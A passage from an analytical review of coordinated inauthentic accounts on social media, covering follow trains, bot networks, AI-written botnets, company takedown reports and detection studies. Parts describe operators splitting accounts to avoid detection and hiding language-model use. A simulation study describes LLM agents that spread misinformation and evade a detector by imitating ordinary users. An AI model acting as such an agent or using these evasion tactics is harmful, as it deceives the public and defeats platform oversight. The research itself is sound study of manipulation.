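Density can therefore mislead when researchers compute it for a whole collection of accounts, so they have to find the cluster before measuring its density. If the closed group sat among 10,000 accounts with no links, the density of the collection would be about 0.0001.

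### Follow trains

A follow train is a post that lists accounts for readers to follow, on the understanding that those accounts will follow back. The account that publishes the list is called the conductor, and the listed accounts are called riders. Torres-Lugo, Yang and Menczer (2020), in *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter*, studied trains among supporters of Donald Trump. They counted a post as a train if it mentioned at least nine accounts and included an image or other media. Starting from one prominent conductor, they traced mentions from account to account and found 182 conductors and 8,126 riders in February 2020.

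The comparison group was 5,567 players of a game from the first weeks of the COVID-19 lockdowns, in which people posted a screenshot of their phone and tagged six friends. The two networks of mentions were about equally dense, at 3.0 and 2.3 links per 10,000 possible ones, but average clustering was 0.13 in the trains and 0.04 in the game. A list of nine riders links the conductor to each rider but doesn't link the riders to one another, so the higher clustering suggests that some accounts both ran trains and rode on other people's.

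Torres-Lugo and colleagues also drew 5,000 random pairs of accounts from each of several groups and checked whether either account followed the other.

| Both accounts were | Pairs with a follow |
|---|---|
| Conductors | 50.3% |
| Riders | 8.2% |
| Other Trump supporters | 2.8% |
| Trump opponents | 2.0% |

None of the sampled pairs connected a Trump supporter with an opponent, so ordinary supporters already formed a separate community. The trains made part of that community much denser.

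The riders had a practical reason to want their follows returned. Once an account followed more than 5,000 others, Twitter limited how far its follows could exceed its followers, so the account had to gain followers before it could follow many more people. Most riders followed about as many accounts as followed them.

The study's best-known result is that riders gained followers about six times as fast after a train mentioned them. This figure, based on 394 riders, is probably too high. The team calculated the rate before the train by dividing each rider's follower count by the account's age. An account that sat idle for nine years and then gained 10 followers a day for a year would have a lifetime average of one a day, so it would seem to grow ten times as fast after a train that had no effect. The team calculated the rate afterwards from the highest follower count within 48 hours, which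 also pushes the estimate up. Trains very likely bring followers, but a fair test would compare growth in the days just before and just after the train.

Most of these accounts probably belonged to people. On a simplified version of Botometer, 39.4% of conductors and 12.0% of riders scored above 0.5, compared with 5.3% of other Trump supporters. Some of these high scorers may also have been people, because Botometer's public training data included accounts labelled as bots for joining follow trains. The conductors' deletions are stronger evidence of abnormal behaviour. They deleted an average of at least 420 posts a day, while other supporters deleted 73.

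Twitter's rules banned this way of gaining followers. By January 2021, Twitter had suspended 22.6% of the conductors and 14.8% of the riders, but also 24% of the people who had played the tagging game, so it does not seem to have targeted trains specifically.

### Follows for credit

Exchange services organise the same trade among strangers. A member earns credit by following or liking other members and spends it on follows or likes. *What They Do in Shadows* (Aggarwal and Kumaraguru, 2014) describes services that made these exchanges automatically. Members authorised an app that could follow people and publish posts in their name, and the service used it to make them follow other customers. The researchers counted 171,234 customers displayed on the websites of 60 such services over four months.

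Every follow a member receives comes from another member, so on average members gain only one follower for each member they follow. Following these accounts also fills their timelines with posts from strangers.

*DECIFE* (Dutta, Aggarwal and Chakraborty, 2021) presents software for recognising members of one such service. The researchers collected data on 11,076 members, whom they describe as real people who also follow accounts out of interest. The software combined each account's profile with several kinds of connection, including who followed whom and who posted about the same topics. It was trained only on members, using their data to set a boundary around typical members, and it classified any new account inside that boundary as a member.

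In a test on 213 members and 213 other users, the software had an AUC of 0.895, where guessing would score 0.5. Three existing methods for detecting fake followers or the accounts that follower sellers supply scored between 0.42 and 0.62. They failed because they were designed to detect accounts that seem fake, and the members' accounts did not seem fake. Twitter had suspended or deleted only 2% of the members that the new software identified.

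The members were sparsely connected. The study's network of 11,289 accounts, nearly all of them members, had 64,669 direct follows, so at most about 0.1% of pairs were linked by a follow. Among ordinary Trump supporters in the follow-train study, the figure was 2.8%. The two samples differ in size and in how the researchers chose them, but the comparison shows that a large exchange can be more sparsely connected than a sincere political community. Of the 25 members that the software missed, 18 had fewer than 25 followers, which left it few connections to analyze.

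### Bots that repost the same politicians

Bots can also boost a shared set of outsiders without boosting one another. Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2019), in *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter*, examined about 1.08 million Italian posts on migration from North Africa, published by 127,275 accounts in early 2019. They kept a link between an author and a reposter only if there were more reposts than expected by chance, given how much the author posted, how popular each post was and how much the other account reposted.

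This left 14,883 accounts. Bots were about 7% of the original accounts but only 2.5% of these, so most bots had no unusual attachment to any author. Among the remaining accounts, the researchers found 22 bots that each boosted more than one member of a group of 22 human users. Nine of those users were among the network's ten most effective spreaders, which the study calls hubs. The group included Matteo Salvini, then Italy's interior minister, and Giorgia Meloni, the leader of another right-wing party.

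According to the study's abstract, the strongest hubs had more bots among their reposters than expected, but the study's table supports this for only two of the top 20. The share of bots among Meloni's reposters was 1.44 times the network's average. Salvini's was 1.06 times the average, or about 80 bots where 75 would be expected. The other 18 hubs were below average, and five of those had no bots.

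One right-wing account shared all its bots with both Salvini and Meloni, but that could mean only one or two bots if the account was among the 18 hubs below the average, each of which had fewer than ten. Caldarelli and colleagues identified bots with a classifier trained on the fake followers that Cresci and colleagues bought in 2013, and it may be less accurate on accounts that repost political content.

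Shared bots do not show that the politicians arranged anything. The test controls for how active and popular the accounts were, but not for their opinions. A program that reposts hostile comments about migration would boost several politicians who make them. If the politicians never repost the bots and the bots never repost one another, reciprocity and clustering are both zero. A search for tight mutual ties would miss such a group, but a coordination network, which compares what accounts repost, could find it.

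### Reposts from a black market

Accounts that sell reposts have even less reason to be connected to one another. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021) studied accounts whose reposts an earlier researcher, Golbeck, had bought. Golbeck published 18 deliberately dull posts from an account with no followers and ordered 100 reposts for each, so nearly every account that reposted them did so for a seller.

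About three and a half years later, 862 of those accounts still existed. Golbeck had also recorded the other accounts that reposted the same customers. Elmas and colleagues added the 5,332 of these that Twitter had since suspended. Seventy percent of the suspended accounts dated from a four-day period in October 2013, but most did not become active until about April 2015, so a rule that flags new accounts would have missed them.

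Most of the 862 surviving accounts seem to have been hijacked. They reposted heavily between March and August 2017, and 33 owners wrote that they had been hacked. One complained that they had tried to delete the reposts but still found more than 2,000 posts on the account.

Elmas and colleagues found no bots that followed one another, but the timing of the reposts gave the accounts away. On posts that customers had paid to promote, reposts came an average of 3.4 seconds apart, compared with 1,469 seconds, or about 24 minutes, on posts with a similar number of reposts by people.

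Individually, the bots did not look overactive. On its busiest day, the average bot posted about 40 times and the average person about 60. A limit of 50 posts a day would have flagged 42% of the people and 16% of the bots.

### What dense ties cost the operator

Dense ties are easy to create and useful to a new account. In the example of 100 accounts, each one starts with 99 followers and some activity under every post, so a visitor may take it for an established user. But anyone who examines one account will find the names of the other 99 under its posts.

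An operator can reduce that risk by splitting the accounts into groups that have nothing to do with one another.

| Arrangement of 100 accounts | Reposts per post | Total reposts | Other accounts exposed by finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 99 | 99,000 | 99 |
| Two groups of 50 | 49 | 49,000 | 49 |
| Ten groups of 10 | 9 | 9,000 | 9 |

In a fully connected group, each repost of a post exposes one account, so the operator cannot expose fewer accounts without getting fewer reposts.

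Having each account repost fewer others protects the network less than splitting it into separate groups does. If each account reposted nine others chosen at random from all 100, posts would also average nine reposts, but an investigator could follow one account to its nine contacts, then to theirs, and soon reach nearly all of the accounts.

Investigations are harder in practice than in this calculation, because genuine users also repost bots, which leads investigators to innocent people. They may also find one small group and be unable to tell that nine others exist.

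### Looser networks

Networks that platforms have removed or researchers have traced are usually much looser than the example. According to *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (2020), 35.9% of the reposts by a set of Russian troll accounts were of posts by other trolls. The rest included posts by news organisations, public figures and bloggers. *Understanding the Communist Party of China's Information Operations* (2021) reports that accounts in a Chinese network mentioned outsiders far more often than one another, which suggests that they were promoting other people's posts.

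Known trolls can follow one another unusually often and still form a sparse network. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026), a study of trolls in Korea, compared 70 troll accounts with 81 others and found that mutual follows were 138 times as common among the trolls. However, the 81 other accounts followed only 55 accounts between them, so few mutual follows were possible. The average troll had mutual follows with two of the other 69, or about 3%. That is close to the share of pairs of ordinary Trump supporters in which at least one follows the other.

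Some evidence also suggests that operators split their accounts into separate groups. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found 542 coordinated accounts in 11 groups and linked this to earlier findings that campaigns use networks that barely overlap, presumably to avoid detection. However, each group may instead have had a different operator.

In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) describe two groups of accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, one of 139 accounts and the other of 58. Both promoted the same invented stories, but through differently numbered versions of one posting tool. Because the groups had no accounts in common, the researchers suggest that the agency deliberately split them to reduce the risk of detection. The lack of overlap is not evidence of a deliberate split, because their method assigns each account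 to exactly one group. The different version numbers may simply mean that the agency updated its tool.

An operator can also prepare for account removals. After Twitter removed thousands of Turkish accounts in 2020, the same operation remained active, according to *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021). Some of its accounts were openly labelled as backups, or as sequels to accounts that Twitter had taken down. The study proposes that these kept the operation's followers together while more discreet accounts sustained the network, but this is an inference made without access to the operators.

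### Searching for shared tools

If accounts avoid following one another, researchers have to look for other things they share. Iannucci and colleagues note that follows and other open ties may not be enough to reveal covert coordination. Pote and colleagues instead used the name of the app that had published each post, which Twitter's data once included. They measured the overlap between the users of two apps as

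$$O = \frac{\text{accounts that used both apps}}{\text{users of the less popular app} + 1}$$

If one app had 12 users, another had 10, and nine accounts used both, the overlap would be 9/11, or 0.82.

One cluster consisted of five obscure apps and 12 accounts from the Russian operation. The accounts only reposted. They shared genuine news from outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Time*, along with posts from false local news accounts such as @TodayPittsburgh. Pote and colleagues conclude that one operator probably controlled the whole cluster, which is convincing because activity through four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours.

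They then tested whether app names help separate known campaign accounts from ordinary users in 26 campaigns. With five other signals, such as shared links and hashtags, the median AUC was 0.56. Adding app names raised it to 0.64, which is better but still far from reliable. X has since removed app names from the data it provides, so outsiders can no longer repeat the analysis on current posts.

### Predicting the next tie

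*ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025) reports much better results on related data. The system it describes looks for accounts in influence operations and forecasts which accounts will interact next. Saeed, King and Huang call every account on a platform's removal lists a troll, whether a person or software ran it.

The forecasting works in these steps:

1. Draw a link between two accounts when one replies to, reposts or mentions the other, and divide the links into weekly snapshots.
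2. Describe each account by whether it is a known troll, how many links it has and how many of its contacts are trolls.
3. Pass this description through a graph neural network, which combines each account's numbers with those of its contacts.
4. Pass the weekly results through a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier weeks.
5. Compare the resulting lists of numbers for two accounts, $z_u$ and $z_v$, to estimate the chance that they will interact in the following week:

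$$P(u,v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_u \cdot z_v}}$$

The product $z_u \cdot z_v$ is large when the two lists have high values in the same places. A product of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a product of 3 gives 95%.

The table shows the AUC for predicting ties between two trolls on X, with and without the information from earlier weeks.

| Campaign | With earlier weeks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.85 | 0.64 |
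| Venezuela | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Iran | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Russia | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.92 | 0.91 |

In four of the five campaigns, the accounts' history predicts who will boost whom much better than a single week of activity does. This is consistent with accounts returning to the same partners.

The forecast starts with accounts already identified as trolls, so it cannot uncover an unknown network on its own. The test was also easier than real use, because it mixed real ties with an equal number of random pairs. In an average week of the Chinese data, only about 5,800 of some 70 billion possible pairs had a tie.

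Saeed and colleagues report detecting trolls on X with an average F1 score of about 98%. That score is hard to interpret because the data came from the trolls' posts, so an ordinary user appeared in the network only if a troll had contacted them. The two kinds of account would have looked different whether or not the trolls were coordinating. Pote and colleagues compared campaign accounts with users who had full records of their own, which probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results. Saeed's team ran a fairer test on Reddit, where they had a public archive of everyone's posts. The F1 score was 96.4%, compared with 92.7% for an earlier method.

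To test whether noise would hide the trolls, the team added artificial links to the ordinary users. The system still found the trolls. The test did not cover operators who rearrange their own accounts, for example by splitting them into small groups.

Saeed and colleagues argue that trolls could evade the system only by coordinating much less, which would reduce them to ordinary spam bots and defeat the purpose of the campaign. That is too optimistic, because ten groups of ten accounts could still give every post nine reposts, which may be enough for an obscure post. Saeed and colleagues are more cautious about errors. They recommend human review and a way to appeal, because a forecast could lead a platform to punish users before they have done anything wrong.

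### Fans, activists and parties

Elmas and colleagues studied how retweet bots differ from real users, such as a football fan who uses Twitter only to repost the club. In their data, reposts made up at least 80% of the activity for 86% of the bots and 9% of the people. A rule based on that 80% threshold would catch most of the bots, but they warn that on live Twitter it would probably also flag thousands of real users.

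Groups raise the same problem. Suppose that 100 members of a band's fan club repost everything the others write. Density, reciprocity and clustering are all 1, as they were for the 100 bots. Every post also has 99 reposts, but each comes from a person who chose to share it.

Accounts can also look coordinated because the people running them share opinions. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) identified 306 accounts that reposted the same posts in discussions of science. They had about as many followers as other accounts and followed about as many accounts. But 96.4% of them held views that the study calls contrarian, compared with about 29% of the rest. One operator might have been promoting those views, or people who held them might have been reposting the same few authors.

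To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs to know who controls the accounts, whether their owners agreed and what readers can find out. The owners of the hijacked accounts clearly did not agree. Pote and colleagues also did not agree to what an app for web games did with their test account. After they authorised the app, it followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four cryptocurrency posts without telling them.

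Malicious accounts are harder to identify when they promote a political party, because real supporters and invented ones can produce the same pattern of reposts. Pote and colleagues also found 28 Venezuelan accounts that used apps with political names, one of them directly tied to the ruling party. Over 80% of the accounts' posts were reposts, and an earlier Stanford report described the apps spreading identical messages in support of Hugo Chávez and later Nicolás Maduro. Someone who installs a party's app and lets it post has agreed to help the party, much like the users of the gun-control app Backfire Trump. If the party had invented the account holders, it would be deceiving readers about how many supporters it had.

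Members of follow trains and exchanges are mostly real people who take part willingly, and anyone can read a train's list of names. The follower counts they produce still mislead people who see only the number, because many of those followers didn't choose the account for what it posts. Disclosing the practice on a profile doesn't solve this either. Some of the Turkish accounts described themselves as retweet accounts, but their reposts counted the same as everyone else's.

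## Bots that write with language models

A bot can like, follow or repost without writing anything, but it needs text to reply. An operator who wanted 200 accounts to answer a minister's post once had to pay people to type, or give the accounts prepared sentences that a filter for duplicates could catch. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer whatever it receives, removes most of that work. ChatGPT made such models cheap and easy to use from late 2022.

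### What a model changes

A language model can turn one complaint into 50 posts that share few words. It can also fit a reply to the post it is answering. If the operator's software stores notes on each account's invented job, age and opinions, the model can keep the account in character for months. It can also choose whether the account likes, reposts, answers or ignores a post. An account that ignores most posts looks more like a person than one that reacts to all of them.

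| Tactic | What a model can add | What the operator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early sharing | A different comment with each link | Accounts that real people follow |
| Mentions | A message that refers to the person's recent posts | A popular user who responds |
| Mass reposts | Almost nothing, since a repost has no text of its own | Many accounts |
| Fake followers | Names, biographies and a few posts | Accounts and phone numbers |
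| Floods of replies | Varied replies that fit the conversation | A post that people are reading |
| Mutual boosting | Believable conversations between the accounts | Readers outside the group |

Ready-made accounts can cost as little as a cent, so readers are usually harder to get than accounts. Varied wording does not hide shared links, reposts or posting times, which analysts can still compare using coordination networks.

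### fox8

The first well-documented malicious botnet (a group of bots under common control) that appeared to write with ChatGPT was active on Twitter in early 2023. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) identified it from ChatGPT refusals that the operator's software had posted by mistake. When ChatGPT refused a request, it often identified itself as an AI language model.

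Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 posts by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which was unrelated to the real news outlet at fox8.com. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of the three websites.

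The three sites, registered on 8 and 9 February 2023, shared an internet address, took their articles from outlets such as Forbes and Vox, and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. On average, only about 3% of a bot's posts linked to them. The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and some posted stolen selfies to look like real people.

The average bot had 74 followers and had posted about 150 times. Of its recent posts, 36% were replies, 38% were reposts or quotes, and 26% were original posts. This mix was similar for most of the bots but varied widely among people, so Yang and Menczer suspect that one program chose each bot's actions according to fixed probabilities.

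The bots also followed one another. Each followed about 13 of the other 1,139, so at most 2.4% of pairs had a follow between them. Yang and Menczer call this network very dense, but that figure is slightly below the one for ordinary Trump supporters in the follow-train study. The evenness of the network is more suspicious than its density, because nearly all the bots had a similar number of followers within the group, unlike the members of most real communities. The bots were also about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as were other accounts that had posted the same phrase about AI.

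The refusals partly show what the operator had asked for. Of 1,205 posts that revealed a bot, 81% came from requests for harmful or hateful content. Another 12% came from tasks that ChatGPT could not do at the time, such as browsing Twitter for posts to reply to. These percentages don't describe the bots' posts in general, because requests that ChatGPT carried out produced no refusal.

Botometer detected almost none of the bots. Its developers had trained that version before ChatGPT's release, and the accounts looked ordinary when examined one at a time. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, gave even the refusals scores near zero, which indicate human writing.

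A detector made by OpenAI did better. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores for each account's posts and compared the 1,140 bots with 1,140 people whose posts dated from before ChatGPT. At the best threshold, 52.7 out of 100, the F1 score was 0.84, but a detector can reach that score while wrongly flagging many people. The bots' scores averaged 57.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and the people's averaged 48.6, with a standard deviation of 9.7. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would catch about 97% of the bots but also flag about a third of the people, which would give the same F1 score.

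The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, or 41%. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring ones by hand. They found only a few that looked suspicious and could not confirm that a language model had written posts for any of them. Very short posts caused many of the false alarms, and the word "amen" alone scored over 60.

### Operations that AI companies caught

Yang and Menczer expected later operators to filter out refusals, or to use models without safeguards. Much of the evidence since then comes from the companies that make the models. These companies can read an operator's requests and search for matching posts online, but they usually lack the platforms' data on who saw those posts. They also miss operators who run a model on their own computers.

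Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The business used Claude to keep the accounts' personas consistent, write their comments, and decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but Anthropic does not report how many of them responded. No post went viral, although the operator seems to have preferred long-term contact with users to viral posts.

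Later cases differ more in how operators used the model than in how the public responded. The table draws on OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Operation | Accounts | The model's work | Response | Source |
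|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the Philippine president | Dozens on TikTok, others on Facebook | Thousands of short comments | Usually none, never more than nine likes, replies or shares | OpenAI, June 2025 |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Six Facebook pages and an unstated number of commenters | Articles and comments | Typically under ten reactions per Facebook post | OpenAI, February 2026 |
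| Promotion of a supposed research institute | Not stated | Posts and replies on five platforms | Few views, though linked Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French agency | 70 for the sites, over 250 commenters | Articles in about 20 languages | Little | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 | Software to run the accounts, rewritten news | No evidence of spread to real communities | Anthropic, September 2026 |
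| Praise for a Kenyan minister | Not stated | Batches of exactly 50 posts | No sign that it reached real people | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 | Reports, speeches and profiles of critics | Not established | Anthropic, September 2026 |

These results probably make such operations look weaker than they are. Anthropic says it stopped several before they could build an audience, and operators who avoid detection may be better at attracting readers. Even so, the pattern is consistent across two companies and many countries. In June 2026, alongside the campaign about data centres, OpenAI described a second Chinese campaign that used ChatGPT for comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no reaction.

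Some operations looked more successful than they were because they generated reactions to their own posts. One Chinese group posted a TikTok video that falsely accused a Pakistani activist of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw the group generate 220 comments for the video, which showed 199 comments, so most of those were probably fake. The group's two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes in total, but OpenAI could not tell how many were real.

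The operator of the Malaysian platform used Claude mainly to write software. This included control panels for the accounts, with a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister. A language model can therefore help bots inflate likes and views, which contain no text, by writing code.

The most elaborate persona was that of a real activist. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts, then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

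Operators have also become more careful to hide their use of language models. Some keep lists of words for the model to avoid, and several have removed the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT. In one article on a Ghanaian website, removing them left a garbled sentence.

### 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones

Researchers have few chances to compare different ways of organising bots in real operations. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares them in a simulated social network of 1,000 agents, which are accounts each controlled by a language model. Of these, 900 behaved as ordinary users with various ages and personalities, and 100 had instructions to spread misinformation.

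At each step, a recommendation system showed posts to the active agents, and the model chose what each should do. The malicious agents could also see how well their group's posts were doing, write notes on what had worked and read one another's notes. In one version, a leader gave them tasks, while in the other they had no leader but could each recognise their partners' posts and decide whether to support them. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

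The leaderless groups drew more likes and reposts from ordinary agents. Ren and colleagues think this is because the leaderless agents tried a wider range of behaviour, while agents with a leader became more alike. The leaderless groups also did better in a second simulation, in which agents tried to sell products by fraud.

The spread of misinformation also depended on the number of malicious agents. Adding one reduced the spread, perhaps because its activity led the recommendation system to concentrate on a few posts at the expense of the rest. Adding more than ten increased the spread, although the increase from each extra agent eventually shrank.

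The team then tested countermeasures. Halfway through one experiment, they put a warning on every post by a malicious agent. Misinformation spread more slowly, and the agents responded by writing more new posts in more careful language. In another experiment, a GPT-4 detector regularly checked agents and banned those it classified as malicious. The remaining agents began to imitate ordinary users, and the detector caught a smaller and smaller share of them.

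Ren and colleagues report that the detector was 94.7% accurate at its second check and 91.3% at its tenth. But 90% of the agents were ordinary at the start, so a detector that banned nobody would have been 90% accurate. The share of malicious agents the detector caught, which fell, is more informative than its accuracy.

The simulation also gave the malicious agents an audience. It connected each pair of agents with a probability of 10%, so the average malicious agent started with ties to about 90 ordinary ones, whereas a newly registered bot on X has no followers. The ordinary users were also language models, so their likes may differ from those of real people. The experiment is good evidence that agents can coordinate without a leader and adapt to bans, but we can't infer from it how many people they would reach.

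In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, Ferrara (2023) suggests using simulated agents to train and test bot detectors. This could help with tactics that nobody has seen in use yet. But a detector trained only on simulations might miss real bots that behave differently.

### The swarm forecast

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) predicts that operators will combine these abilities. It defines a malicious AI swarm by five properties, most of which real operations have shown separately, at least in part.

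| Property of a swarm | In documented operations | In Ren and colleagues' simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Yes | Yes |
| A shared goal with varied content | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptation to reactions in real time | In conversations with individuals | Yes |
| Little human oversight | In parts of some operations | Yes |
| Activity across several platforms | Yes | No |

None of the operations in the companies' reports clearly had all five. The Iranian opposition group came close. Its shared AI agent kept long-term notes and could produce content without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved the agent's work.

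The rest of the argument is a forecast. A single operator might run thousands of personas that join different communities and gradually make a minority view look like common opinion. The swarm could test many versions of a message, keep the ones that worked and continue for years. The agents might also influence one another and drift from their instructions, which would be a problem for both the operator and investigators.

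Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms, governments and users respond. They acknowledge that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but think AI could overcome the cost and slow pace of operations that rely on people.

They recommend that platforms continuously look for unusual coordination and let outsiders audit the results. They prefer this to judging whether posts are true because it does not require anyone to decide what counts as misinformation. They admit that genuine campaigns can show similar coordination, and that operators could train a swarm to imitate those campaigns.

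### Who sees the posts

Sceptics reply that operators were never short of text but lacked readers, which a language model does not supply. The best evidence comes from a content farm linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. One of its users generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each published by a different account. The most-viewed post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

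The number of followers is a more likely explanation for the difference in popularity than the wording of the posts, as OpenAI also concluded. Wording alone is unlikely to have made one post 2,600 times as popular as another from the same batch, although six posts are a small sample and some may have been better worded than others.

A much larger Chinese operation had similar trouble finding readers. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit the operation's progress reports. According to one report, the unit had published more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. The operation seems to have used other models for its posts, including Chinese ones that run on an operator's own computers.

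Lack of readers would also limit a swarm's ability to learn. Suppose that one version of a message gets a reaction from 1% of viewers and another from 1.2%. A common rule of thumb for the number of views each version needs is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the average reaction rate and $d$ is the difference between the two rates. That many views give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Here, $p$ is 0.011 and $d$ is 0.002, so each version needs about 43,500 views. At 57 views per post, that would take more than 760 posts. Schroeder and colleagues imagine a swarm running millions of small tests, but they add that it would need enough feedback to learn from.

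Some operators try to reach audiences that other people have built. In the data-centre campaign, operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and asked ChatGPT for messages urging a YouTuber to let a guest criticise American policy. Another operation, probably Russian, had few followers on its Facebook pages but placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who does not appear to exist. Anthropic found that the operations with the widest real reach published through state media, including radio and television.

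A swarm might still build an audience slowly, by having useful or friendly conversations until people followed its accounts. Using a language model for this costs much less than paying staff. The business that Anthropic described in 2025 appears to have been trying this, but no public evidence shows how many real followers it gained.

Some tactics need hardly any readers. A scam, for example, needs only one victim at a time. OpenAI found a group, probably in Cambodia, that paid for advertisements aimed at Indonesian men and sent those who responded to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The group's messages suggest that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at once, though OpenAI could not verify this. Articles meant to influence future language models may need no human readers. Schroeder and colleagues point to the Pravda network, which copies pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds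 of websites that few people visit, and suggest that the articles are meant to be collected as training data.

Harassment doesn't depend on a large audience, because the target receives the messages. The progress reports from China describe abusive replies on X to Hui Bo, a critic of the government. The operators claimed that when Hui argued back, they filed thousands of complaints about the responses. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not establish whether the complaints were the reason.

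## What the tactics do to reach, opinion and communities

An operator who buys 5,000 likes for a post may only raise its like count. But more people may see the post, some of them may come to believe it, and an argument in the replies may leave people less willing to deal with one another. Researchers need different evidence for each of these outcomes.

| Outcome | What researchers can measure | What that leaves open |
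|---|---|---|
| Higher counts | Likes, reposts and followers | Whether anyone real saw the post |
| More human viewers | Views, or how many different people react | Whether they believed it |
| Changed beliefs | Survey answers before and after contact with the accounts | Whether the contact caused the change |
| Changed relations | Who reposts, follows or answers whom over time | Whether bots caused the change |

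A tactic can have one effect without others. The repeated reposts that Toya and colleagues studied raised the repost count but apparently reached the same followers again. Abuse can drive someone out of a discussion without changing anyone's mind.

### One fake vote

Good experimental evidence shows that visible popularity sways people. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site whose users voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one fake up-vote, gave others one fake down-vote and left the rest alone. The site showed each comment's score beside it but did not sort comments by score, so a fake vote could not move a comment to where more people would see it.

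The first person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched one. Comments given a fake up-vote ended up with scores 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect on scores, because other users voted the comments back up.

Comments received fake votes at random, so differences in quality cannot explain the result. This supports the idea that an operator can attract some real likes by buying a few fake ones. The down-vote results suggest that making an opponent look unpopular is harder, because other users may defend them.

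But real people have to see the post first. Suppose that 5% of viewers normally like a post and that fake likes raise this to 6.6%, the same proportional increase. The post would gain 160 real likes if it had 10,000 viewers, but about one if it had 57, as many as the least-viewed Rybar-linked post.

The experiment also tested a single vote on a site where most scores were small. A thousand fake likes might have a stronger effect or might make people suspicious. Clicking an arrow to vote also takes less conviction than changing one's view of a politician.

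### Whose posts people passed on

In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) compared how much attention different accounts received on Twitter during France's Yellow Vest protests in late 2018 (about 880,000 users) and the Catalan referendum of 2017 (about 630,000 users). De Domenico had already studied the referendum with Stella and Ferrara.

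Their software classified about four in ten accounts as unverified bots. Fewer than 1% behaved like bots but had Twitter's verification badge, which at the time marked accounts that Twitter considered authentic and of public interest. This group included news organisations, journalists and public figures.

To estimate how many reposts each group would receive by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels among the accounts. Verified accounts received far more reposts than in the shuffled data. Bots reposted others more than expected but did not receive significantly more reposts. After allowing for differences such as the number of followers, bots did slightly better than ordinary people and much worse than verified accounts. Few accounts reposted each other, and those that did were mostly human, so bots that reposted others were rarely reposted in return.

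The researchers also checked whether bots had made some news outlets more prominent on Twitter than on the web. Outlets that ranked higher on Twitter had more bots reposting them, but also more people, and the proportion of bots among their reposters made no difference.

These results make it unlikely that bots were leading voices in either event. However, they might not show the influence of a bot that only reposts a politician, because any success it had would be counted in the politician's total. González-Bailón and De Domenico also say they did not test whether bots hijacked hashtags or manipulated the ranking of posts. Their figure of 40% bots depends on a classifier whose accuracy on unfamiliar accounts they call an open problem.

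### How much most people saw

A campaign can reach millions of people and still show most of them very little of its content. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts that could have appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. They collected all 1.2 billion posts published over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and looked for accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence operations.

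About 63% of respondents could have seen at least one post from the Internet Research Agency. Roughly 51 million American adults used Twitter, so Eady and colleagues estimate that the campaign potentially reached 32 million of them.

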